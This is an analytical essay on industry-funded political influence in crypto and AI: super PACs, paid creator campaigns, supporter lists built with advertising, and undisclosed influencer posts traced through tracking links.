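In March 2024, six YouTubers and the football player Trevor Lawrence agreed to pay a combined $1,359,485 to settle FTX customers' claims over their paid promotion of the company. The YouTubers were Kevin Paffrath, Tom Nash, Brian Jung, Andrei Jikh, Jeremy Lefebvre and Graham Stephan. FTX had reported over 1.2 million registered users, so the settlements came to about $1.13 per user before lawyers' fees of up to a third. *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval of First Tranche of Settlements* (2024) argued that a trial was unlikely to produce more, because FTX had paid these promoters relatively little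 and many of them could not afford a larger sum.

Promoters who kept fighting did better at first. In May 2025, Judge K. Michael Moore dismissed 12 of the 14 claims against them. Most of those claims failed because the customers had not shown that the promoters knew about the fraud or intended to deceive, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims* (2025). Claims under Florida and Oklahoma securities law survived, and the judge let the customers revise the others. Later that month, the customers filed a new complaint of more than 500 pages, Front Office Sports reported. This time the defendants included an intermediary, the talent agency Creators Agency.

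By May 2026 ten promoters had settled, including the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, who agreed to pay $1.8 million. That month FTX's former law firm, Fenwick & West, agreed to pay $54 million while denying wrongdoing, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026).

It is hard to prove that a YouTuber knew what FTX was doing with customers' deposits, and many probably didn't. Under section 17(b), the SEC doesn't have to prove that they knew, only the payment and the missing disclosure. But even if YouTubers had fully disclosed their fees, viewers would not have learned that FTX was stealing from its customers.

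### Stand With Crypto

In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, accusing it of operating without the registration that securities law requires. On 14 August Coinbase launched the Stand With Crypto Alliance. Blockworks' *Coinbase launches nonprofit to advance crypto legislation* notes that the alliance was a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it could keep its donors private.

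Coinbase called the Stand With Crypto Alliance crypto's "first true grassroots movement", according to The Block's *Coinbase launches advocacy organization ahead of upcoming votes on key legislation*. Its launch announcement, excerpted in Geek News Central's *Coinbase Introduces The Stand With Crypto Alliance* (2023), promised to turn the crypto community into "a core constituency" and said more than 50 million Americans held a digital asset. The National Smokers Alliance had also claimed to speak for 50 million people.

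The group called the people who signed up "advocates". It reported 52,000 sign-ups on the first day, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase launches Stand with Crypto Alliance*, and more than a million by 2024. These figures don't measure how many people did anything after signing up, but an early report gives some idea. By late October 2023 the group had raised $2 million from 80,000 people, and supporters had used its tools for more than 16,000 calls and emails to Congress, about one for every five people. Half the money came from Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase-Backed Advocacy Group Enlists Crypto Masses, Raises $2M From 80,000* (2023).

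Stand With Crypto gave politicians letter grades for their positions on crypto, much as the National Rifle Association does on guns. It also set up local chapters, whose members sometimes wrote to or called their representatives. The group organised at least four visits to the Capitol, where supporters asked for policies that Coinbase also favoured, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The publisher of Transformer, an AI news publication, is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has funders that also support AI safety work. This matters because the article is mainly about an AI industry group.

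The visits probably helped the industry more than the number of advocates would suggest. Transformer argues that the visits let the industry present its demands as the wishes of ordinary people instead of a few executives. A senator can refuse a meeting with Coinbase's lobbyists more easily than one with constituents who own crypto.

Coinbase announced that it had created Stand With Crypto, so this was not a hidden front group like the National Smokers Alliance. Calling it "grassroots" is harder to defend, because a company started it and that company's chief executive provided half of the early money. Many members presumably owned crypto and wanted friendlier rules. The evidence supports calling it a company-organised campaign with real supporters.

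### Fairshake

Fairshake is the industry's main super PAC. It has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats. Its largest donors have been Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2024 the three committees spent roughly $130 million on congressional races. Transformer reports that they made crypto the biggest industry spender in that year's general election.

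Transformer found no formal connection between Fairshake and Stand With Crypto, but the two groups often pursued the same goals. Stand With Crypto could identify a politician as hostile to crypto, and Fairshake had enough money to threaten that politician's career. Fairshake's public donor reports showed its ties to Coinbase.

Fairshake's advertisements were less informative. Early in 2024 it spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Its advertisements attacked her over campaign donations and did not mention crypto. Porter lost in the primary, though she had already been behind in the polls. In Ohio, Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the banking committee and was sceptical of crypto. Those advertisements also focused on subjects other than crypto.

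Political advertisers normally talk about whatever they think will sway voters, and federal law did not require Fairshake to explain its interest in a race. The advertisements named the committee that paid for them, but the names "Fairshake" and "Defend American Jobs" gave no hint of crypto, just as "Get Government Off Our Back" had given no hint of cigarettes. Viewers had to look up the donors to learn why anyone was spending so much against Porter.

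### Was there a crypto vote?

Stand With Crypto began its case for a crypto voting bloc with its figure of 50 million owners. A Federal Reserve survey found that only 7% of American adults, about 18 million people, had held or used crypto in 2023. Surveys define ownership and recruit respondents differently, so neither figure is exact, but the first is nearly three times the second.

Owning crypto does not mean voting on it, either. The industry's strongest polling evidence came from a 2024 Harris Poll survey commissioned by Digital Currency Group, a crypto investment company. About one in five voters in six contested states called crypto a major issue in the election. But the pollsters asked about crypto by name, and people can call many issues major when asked about each one. To show that a crypto voting bloc existed, pollsters would have to find people who would vote for a candidate because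 of crypto even if they preferred the opponent on the economy or abortion.

Critics think that very few such people existed. Transformer refers to evidence that "there really never was a significant group of crypto voters" and says that journalists who reported it had to add that Stand With Crypto's numbers contradicted it. Fairshake's choices give the critics some support. Its $40 million of advertising in Ohio didn't mention crypto, although its strategists would have had good reason to mention it if they had believed it moved many votes there. The industry could reply that crypto owners already got the message from Stand With Crypto, so television was better used to reach everyone else. Even a small bloc of crypto voters could decide a close race.

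Brown ran for the Senate again in the 2026 midterms, and crypto committees again put about $40 million behind his opponent, but this time Brown won. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the committees' total midterm spending at more than $170 million. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) puts the industry's total at roughly $200 million.

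Molly White, a longtime critic of the crypto industry who publishes the newsletter Citation Needed, counted the results for crypto and AI super PACs together. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats that their candidates were certain to win, but nearly three-quarters of their money went to competitive races. They lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, having spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A committee can therefore report a high win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, without changing many results.

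The losses don't prove that the money had no effect. Democrats did well across the country, and some of the losing candidates might have done worse without help. Similarly, the 2024 result in Ohio doesn't prove that Fairshake's spending there was decisive, though it looked that way, because Republicans did well that year. Brown's result matched the national trend in both years. The evidence fits a small number of committed crypto voters much better than the large constituency that Coinbase described.

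### What the industry obtained in 2025 and 2026

Politicians may still have feared Fairshake, whether or not crypto voters formed a bloc. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. That July, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law requires issuers to hold enough cash or similarly safe assets to back the tokens, but it also gives stablecoins the clear legal status that companies had wanted. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called its approach "light-touch".

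The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, which would divide authority over crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller regulator. If fewer tokens counted as securities, section 17(b) would cover fewer paid endorsements. The House passed the bill by 294 to 134 on 17 July 2025, according to DeFi Rate (2026). On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking it up, short of the 60 votes needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026).

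The industry's campaign may have helped pass the GENIUS Act, but there are other explanations. Trump had promised to support crypto, and his family has crypto businesses. His election also changed the leadership of the SEC. Many members of Congress had reasons unrelated to Fairshake to favour stablecoins. For example, issuers buy US government debt to back them.

The Senate votes also show how hard it is to judge the effect of campaign spending. In 2024, Protect Progress spent about $10 million each to help elect the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin to the Senate. Both voted for the GENIUS Act in 2025, but so did 16 other Democrats. No Democrat voted to advance the Clarity Act the following year. Gallego and Slotkin may have been grateful for the help, or they may have judged each bill for themselves.

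### From crypto to AI

Chris Lehane, a political strategist and former lawyer in the Clinton White House, often gets credit for combining a super PAC with a citizens' group in the crypto industry's campaign. He had used a similar method at Airbnb, where he helped organise hosts into clubs that lobbied city governments. He then worked for a crypto investment firm and joined Coinbase's board in 2024. He is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

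Josh Vlasto, an adviser to Fairshake, also became one of the leaders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors and executives set up in 2025. Like Fairshake, it supports candidates from both parties who favour its donors' approach to regulation.

The crypto and AI campaigns share some funders. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z, which invests in both industries and so stands to gain from light regulation of either. According to Transformer, the super PAC Leading the Future had raised at least $50 million by early 2026 from Andreessen and Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans' donations and Lehane's job at OpenAI don't make the super PAC an OpenAI project.

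Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which has built its own list of supporters. Transformer sees Stand With Crypto as the model and argues that such a list is even more useful in AI, because voters in both parties resent the influence of billionaire executives. But crypto owners had an obvious reason to join Stand With Crypto, since friendlier rules might make their tokens more valuable. Most chatbot users have no comparable stake in an AI bill, so an AI group may find it harder to turn them into committed supporters.

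Crypto money has also gone to people who warn of AI risk. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made grants to AI safety groups, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company that says safety is central to its work. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. By early 2026 Anthropic was the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a group that favours stricter AI rules and presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer notes that Anthropic was itself worth $380 billion.

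## Build American AI: scripted videos and a supporter list built with ads

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to push for light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It is a super PAC that passes most of its money to other committees, including Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026 a third committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favour data centres.

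The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on AI policy itself. It hired creators to make videos and used online ads to collect the names of more than 500,000 supporters.

### The donors

Four people gave almost all the money the network has had to report. *Leading the Future*, Molly White's tracker of federal filings at Citation Needed, lists $80.8 million in donations for the 2026 elections. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000.

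The network's own total is much larger. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million. *The Influence Machine*, a commentary on the network, describes that figure as contributions and commitments. This would explain part of the gap, because committees report a donation only once they receive it. Some of the committed money may never arrive. Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Other money may have gone to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

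*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai's (2026) investigation for Bellingcat, gives a third figure, $125 million, and attributes it to federal filings. The tracker's lower total fits the network's reported cash better. If $125 million were right, Leading the Future should have had roughly $73 million left after paying out about $52 million. But *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the whole network's reported cash at only $34 million.

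The donors' jobs have drawn particular attention to OpenAI and the software company Palantir. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and The Texas Tribune (2026) names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among the network's backers. Both companies say they have no part in the network. The Brockmans gave in their own names, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. But Build American AI has no public list of donors that outsiders could use to check such denials.

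Build American AI started in late 2025 with plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Federal records show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of that year. That is at most 5% of the planned spending, and the source of the rest is unknown.

Some of the super PAC's spending is also hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. A super PAC must report whom it pays, but the public can learn little from a new company's name about who did the work. A watchdog group alleges that the arrangement breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

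### The creator campaign

On 1 May 2026 Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who had exposed Chorus, reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying creators through an agency called SM4. The campaign had a lifestyle phase and a phase about competition with China. Creators received a sample script and an offer of $5,000, about 60 times the average payment in the flu-shot campaign. One script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

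According to *The Influence Machine*, the campaign chose creators, especially women who post about family and daily life, for their "left-of-center" audiences. These viewers might well have distrusted the same message from a venture capitalist or a Republican consultant. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a network of people campaigning against AI laws who used to work for Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that was also important in the crypto campaign.

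Some of the posts were labeled as ads but did not name the sponsor. Viewers could at least see that someone had paid for them, which the soda posts did not disclose. But an "ad" on a lifestyle account is usually for a company's product, so a viewer could reasonably have thought the post was promoting an AI product. Colorado's vaccine posts, by contrast, named the health department.

Naming Build American AI would have helped viewers, but perhaps not much. Few would have recognised the group, and its name gives no hint of Andreessen Horowitz or a super PAC. But an interested viewer could have searched for the name and found the group's connection to Leading the Future.

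Some creators declined the offers, though, as with Fazze, that doesn't show how common it was to refuse.

When Build American AI launched, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, had told Axios that the wider effort would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups". There is a reasonable case for doing so, since AI is useful to many families and people in both parties worry about falling behind China. Left-leaning parents are as entitled to hear those arguments as anyone else, and a sponsor is free to look for messengers they trust.

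The script is harder to defend because a paid agency supplied the line "I'm Team USA," which is a statement of personal conviction. The line also leaves out what the network wants from Congress. A viewer could agree that America should lead in AI and still want her state to regulate it, which Leading the Future is trying to prevent.

Build American AI's name has since appeared in one post on X that its author had labeled as an ad. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found the post among those from more than 80 accounts that it linked to Urban Legend, a different marketing company. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. No regulator is known to have acted over the SM4 videos.

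### The supporter list

Transformer found that most of the people Build American AI describes as "grassroots" advocates had probably signed up through paid advertising. By the beginning of March 2026, Build American AI's sign-up ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 million to 12 million views on Google's and Meta's platforms. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and to give their contact details.

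For 500,000 names, that works out at $1.00 to $1.20 each, not counting staff or production. There was one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views, a high rate for online advertising, so some supporters may have joined in other ways. The network's leaders later told Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that the list had close to one million names. The cost of the additional names is unknown because the spending figures stop in March.

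Readers have good reason to be cautious about Transformer's choice of target and its description of the list as bought, because the funding of its publisher, the Tarbell Center, is disputed. But the view counts and costs come from the platforms' own data, which other reporters can check. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions about the campaign.

A sign-up shows only that a person was willing to give contact details in response to a short message, not that they knew who funded the group or wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Even someone who wanted much stricter regulation could have agreed with some of the advertisements. One said that "Congress must act now", and another asked people to support President Trump's call for a national standard.

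Build American AI had not explained what the national standard should contain. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer found on the group's website was the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations" in a template letter to legislators. Other advertisements more directly opposed "state-by-state AI rules", so people who responded to those had a much better idea of what they were supporting.

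Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions had used a similar ambiguity to collect signatures for weaker smoking rules. Build American AI's version is less misleading, because a national standard could include real restrictions on AI companies. But the group can't fairly claim that everyone who wanted Congress to act also supports lighter regulation.

Political groups commonly build lists through advertising, and Transformer acknowledges that policy groups of every kind present themselves favourably. The list appears to contain many real people. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action and has an obvious interest in discrediting the list, dismissed it as "vaporware". Build American AI can now ask several hundred thousand people to write to Congress, even if only a few do.

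As with Stand With Crypto, calls and emails to Congress would be better evidence of commitment than the number of names. On its own, the list is weak evidence of public opinion, since half a million people is about 0.2% of American adults. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their own area. People can oppose a local data centre and still favour a single federal AI law, but the poll makes a large popular movement behind the industry seem unlikely.

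### Opposite messages for different voters

The network spent far more on election advertising. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates and found that AI money paid for opposite political messages. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Both committees had received $20 million from Leading the Future.

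Neither advertisement mentioned AI. The closest Gober's ad came was mentioning his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds one super PAC for each party, did the same thing. Anthropic has given it $40 million. In Texas, its Republican super PAC ran an ad supporting Carlos De La Cruz, while its Democratic one ran an ad supporting Colin Allred. These ads did not mention AI either. Koltai found that the network's messages about Trump also varied with the audience.

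*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its donations to the nonprofit Public First Action may not be used on elections. Even so, the group has given its super PACs more than $24 million. Because it doesn't have to publish its donors, outsiders can't easily tell whose money that was.

AI companies and their leading figures on both sides had given over $180 million to political groups by late September, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre wants to end unlimited election spending and criticises both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's.

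These advertisements may have been true. McAdams may well have opposed Trump's movement, and Gober plainly supports it. A donor who cares about one issue can honestly back politicians from both parties. The committees behind the advertisements were on public record, unlike the sponsor of the SM4 videos, and Leading the Future had to report its donors.

But, like Fairshake's, the advertisements didn't tell voters why the committees were spending the money. A Democrat in Utah who liked McAdams for standing up to MAGA had no reason to suspect that the same fund was promoting a MAGA candidate in Texas. If McAdams later votes on an AI bill, the donors may expect his support, though the ads that helped persuade his voters never mentioned AI. The same applies to the candidates Public First helped.

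### How the candidates fared

AI super PACs of both kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million of that across 50 races: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores.

Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The race became the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

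The network then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two camps' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He thinks they had realised how unpopular AI had become. They may also have wanted goodwill from politicians who were going to win anyway. White (2026) attributes the same strategy to Fairshake in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

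Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election, about $5 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. Government That Works PAC ran an advertisement saying that data centres were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign. Newsweek described that committee, too, as a dark-money group.

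The donations gave Graham's opponents an effective line of attack, but they may not be why she lost. She had said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers," so Andrews could have used the nickname even without the super PAC's involvement. As in the crypto races, the Democrats' strong year is another explanation, and it applies equally to the defeat of Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom the network supported with $590,428.

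In a Florida House race, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $259,574 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First's Republican committee spent $857,426 supporting his challenger, Scott Singer. Public First did better in Nebraska, where it spent about $274,000 supporting the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. But most of the Republicans either camp supported in the closest races lost.

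*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

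## Urban Legend: tracing undisclosed posts about AI policy

Super PACs have to report their spending, but creators don't have to report their fees to anyone. However, an agency that pays by results has to track the clicks each creator brings in, and outsiders can see part of that tracking in its links. In November 2026 Model Republic used such links to connect more than 80 influencers on X to Urban Legend, an American marketing agency.

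Two former Trump administration staffers founded Urban Legend in 2020, according to INDY Week's summary of a WIRED investigation. Many of its creators have fairly small followings. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts on X with the company's tracking links, most of them unrelated to AI. Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now director of the FBI, posted such links until November 2024. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI. They ran for more than a year, and the latest ended on 10 November 2026.

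The Midas Project, Model Republic's parent, began as an AI safety group and campaigns against AI companies it considers careless or secretive. It says it takes no direct contributions from the companies it monitors or their leaders. That policy doesn't exclude foundations that also fund AI safety work. But Model Republic published its data on the links, so people who distrust it can check them.

### From a shortened link to an agency

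A typical post contained a link shortened with the service Bitly. Millions of people use such links, so the link alone proved nothing.

Clicking the link sent a reader almost instantly through another address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. That address carried a code for the creator and the campaign. Websites routinely count their own visitors, but here an intermediary counted them before they arrived. The codes show that the posts shared a tracking system and that whoever ran it wanted to know which creator had delivered each click. They don't show that anyone paid for the post. Someone who copied a creator's link into their own post would have copied the codes too.

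The reader then reached the article, whose address often included a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Site owners use these tags to see who sent them traffic, so the tag is good evidence of who ran the system. However, it is only text added by whoever made the link, and some links had none.

Older evidence also points to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED identified another address, exc.to, that the agency used for its creators' links. One creator who used these links confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with the agency. Links from exc.to were passing through mycreator.studio as early as 2021, which ties that tracking address to Urban Legend without relying on the tags.

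Model Republic also found that every tag that identified a source included Urban Legend, and concluded that the agency appears to be the only user of mycreator.studio. This is probably right but harder to prove, because another user might not have tagged its links.

### Payment per conversion

The main evidence that creators earned money from these posts is Urban Legend's business model. WIRED reported that the agency pays creators for each click or other action. An archived copy of its web application from December 2023 includes terms that give creators fees for "Conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. Kaya Jones, who shared over 100 tracked links, including some about AI, posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?" with a referral link to the agency.

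Many of the creators were therefore probably paid, but this doesn't prove that anyone was paid for a particular post. The terms were almost three years old when the investigation appeared, and a creator might have earned nothing from a link that nobody clicked. Model Republic wrote that the creators had "likely been paid".

Some of the news coverage was less careful. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the payments as fact in its headline. The article's description gave the creators' reach as 14 million followers, a total that probably counts many people more than once, since conservative accounts tend to share an audience. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) also presented the payments as fact in its headline, although its description included the word "allegedly".

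Most of the posts gave no sign of sponsorship, though the labeled post that named Build American AI was an exception. Missing labels are normal on the platform. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) studied over 100 million Twitter posts about brands and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones did not disclose their sponsorship, with a lower bound of 82%. They had to infer which posts were sponsored, so neither figure is exact. If the figures are even roughly right, the creators who posted about AI were no more secretive than people promoting ordinary products.

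### What the posts promoted

Each campaign sent readers to a different web page. Most of the pages either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, or supported the administration's position on China and AI chips. One, headed "Woke AI Exposed," was on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative group. Most pages outside these two groups argued against regulation or for the industry in some other way. Only three articles urged caution about AI or took a pro-safety position.

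Several campaigns helped Nvidia, which designs the chips that most leading AI companies use. One promoted the company's letter on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Another shared an interview with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026. A third promoted an article titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", about the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

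People who care about American leadership in AI disagree about those sales. Supporters say the sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents say the chips will strengthen China's military and its AI companies. In January 2026, several Republican committee chairs in Congress backed a bill to tighten review of such exports. A conservative reader who saw only the posts could easily have thought the whole party supported the sales.

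### Articles that were probably bought too

The campaigns' funders appear to have paid for articles as well as creators' posts. Trending Politics, a conservative site, filed four of the five articles it contributed to these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". If readers could see that category, those who followed a link from a creator's post learned more about the funding from the article than from the post.

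Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, published some policy editorials without a byline in its first two months, and an Urban Legend campaign promoted every one of them. Upward News, which sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", also published the article on "American AI dominance" without a byline. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours of publication. It seems more likely that the promotion was arranged in advance, though a quick agency could have spotted the article and started promoting it in that time. None of the three sites responded to Model Republic.

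A paid post can mislead readers more when it links to what looks like a news report making the same claim. A sceptical follower who clicks through to check the claim may take the report as independent confirmation, even if the same sponsor paid for both.

### Who the clients were

Urban Legend knows who hired it but declined to comment. Without its records, outsiders can only look at who benefited from each campaign and whose material it promoted.

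The evidence of Build American AI's involvement is the post that named it. The evidence is weaker for Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI. Some of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. The group therefore had an obvious interest in those campaigns, but another organisation that liked his articles could also have paid to spread them.

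Nvidia stood to gain from posts that supported its sales to China, but so did its investors, and the administration's allies had their own reasons to defend Trump's decision. The American Beverage Association came under similar suspicion after the soda posts. Nobody has publicly established that Nvidia bought any of these campaigns or knew about them.

It is unlikely that a single client paid for all two dozen. OpenAI's president is a major donor to Build American AI's parent super PAC, so the nonprofit would have had little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI. An industry sponsor is also unlikely to have paid for the three cautious articles. Urban Legend has run conflicting campaigns on other subjects too, which suggests that it works for whoever pays.

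### The chip bill of January 2026

Model Republic had made a similar accusation ten months earlier, on less evidence. Its article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* concerned the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill to review chip exports. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced the bill, and Microsoft and two think tanks had endorsed it. Trump formally approved the H200 sales on 14 January, and starting the next day, conservative influencers attacked the bill in similar terms. Model Republic inferred that the posts had a shared source.

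Mast went further on 17 January, telling Huang on X that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Mast was defending his own bill. Similar posts over a few days don't show whether anyone paid for them, let alone who, because Trump's approval had just put chip exports in the news and partisan commentators often copy each other. Tracking codes are much better evidence than similar wording, because creators who merely agree with each other have no reason to use the same ones.

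In November 2026, Model Republic also published *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. Those accounts belonged to invented people, whereas Urban Legend's creators are real and many of them may agree with what they post.

### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

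On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic because he feared AI companies were racing towards a disaster. His posts had 173 million views by 25 September. Politicians called for regulation, and the heads of several AI companies endorsed ways of "pacing" development. Critics then attacked the people giving the warnings in a wave of posts, calling them a cult, tying them to the left and accusing them of running a paid influence campaign.

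In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was leading these attacks. He runs the Midas Project and so had a personal stake in the answer. He had also been in conflict with OpenAI, which had subpoenaed his organisation. He discussed this on *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument. One was that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, was a "doomer cult". Another was that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. A third criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The arguments were old, but each became much more common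 immediately after Coxon's resignation.

According to Johnston, much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and Alliance for the Future, a dark-money group that opposes regulation. He also names the podcast All-In, which has ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action. Others who posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, had no known industry ties. A few critics were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

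The study shows that people with a financial or political interest were prominent in the backlash, but it can't show how much of it they caused. Johnston searched for accounts that made these attacks, so his sample leaves out people who criticised AI safety groups in different terms. He also did not analyse the groups' defenders in the same way. Many of them would probably also have posted more after 8 September, and some would have had ties to the same few funders.

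The timing is weak evidence of coordination because everyone was reacting to the same event. Coxon's posts spread at least as suddenly, and Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon "stumbled into this new powder keg" without knowing what would follow. Researchers had quit over safety before and got little attention, but by September a year of striking AI results had made the public more anxious. If Coxon's warning could reach millions of people without a plan, the reaction to it could too.

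Connections between accounts don't prove coordination either, because people who work in the same industry or support the same president often read and repost each other. An Andreessen Horowitz partner who attacks AI regulation under their own name isn't hiding where the money comes from. A shared brief, payment records, or something like Urban Legend's tracking codes would have made Johnston's case much stronger.

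Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. He argues that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The accusers were already making their case in 2025, when David Sacks described the AI safety movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2025) presented the argument alongside a map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, that showed hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs concerned with extinction from AI, which she calls an "inflated ecosystem". On this view, a few wealthy donors have made a fringe fear look like the independent conclusion of many institutions.

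Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this is supposed to work. The foundation, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, describes a self-reinforcing system. AI companies commission safety tests, and the organisations that run them publicise alarming results. Philanthropists then subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear increases demand for outside evaluators and regulators. According to the report, some investors in AI companies also fund the institutions that assess those companies. The people who define the danger would end up officially judging it, with influence over which AI systems the public may use and what those systems can say.

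An evaluator such as METR has a real conflict of interest, because it gains work and influence when governments take its warnings seriously. But this doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, any more than earning money from illness shows that doctors' diagnoses are wrong. Some of the foundation's evidence has little to do with its argument, such as the political views of METR's chief executive, which don't affect the quality of METR's tests.

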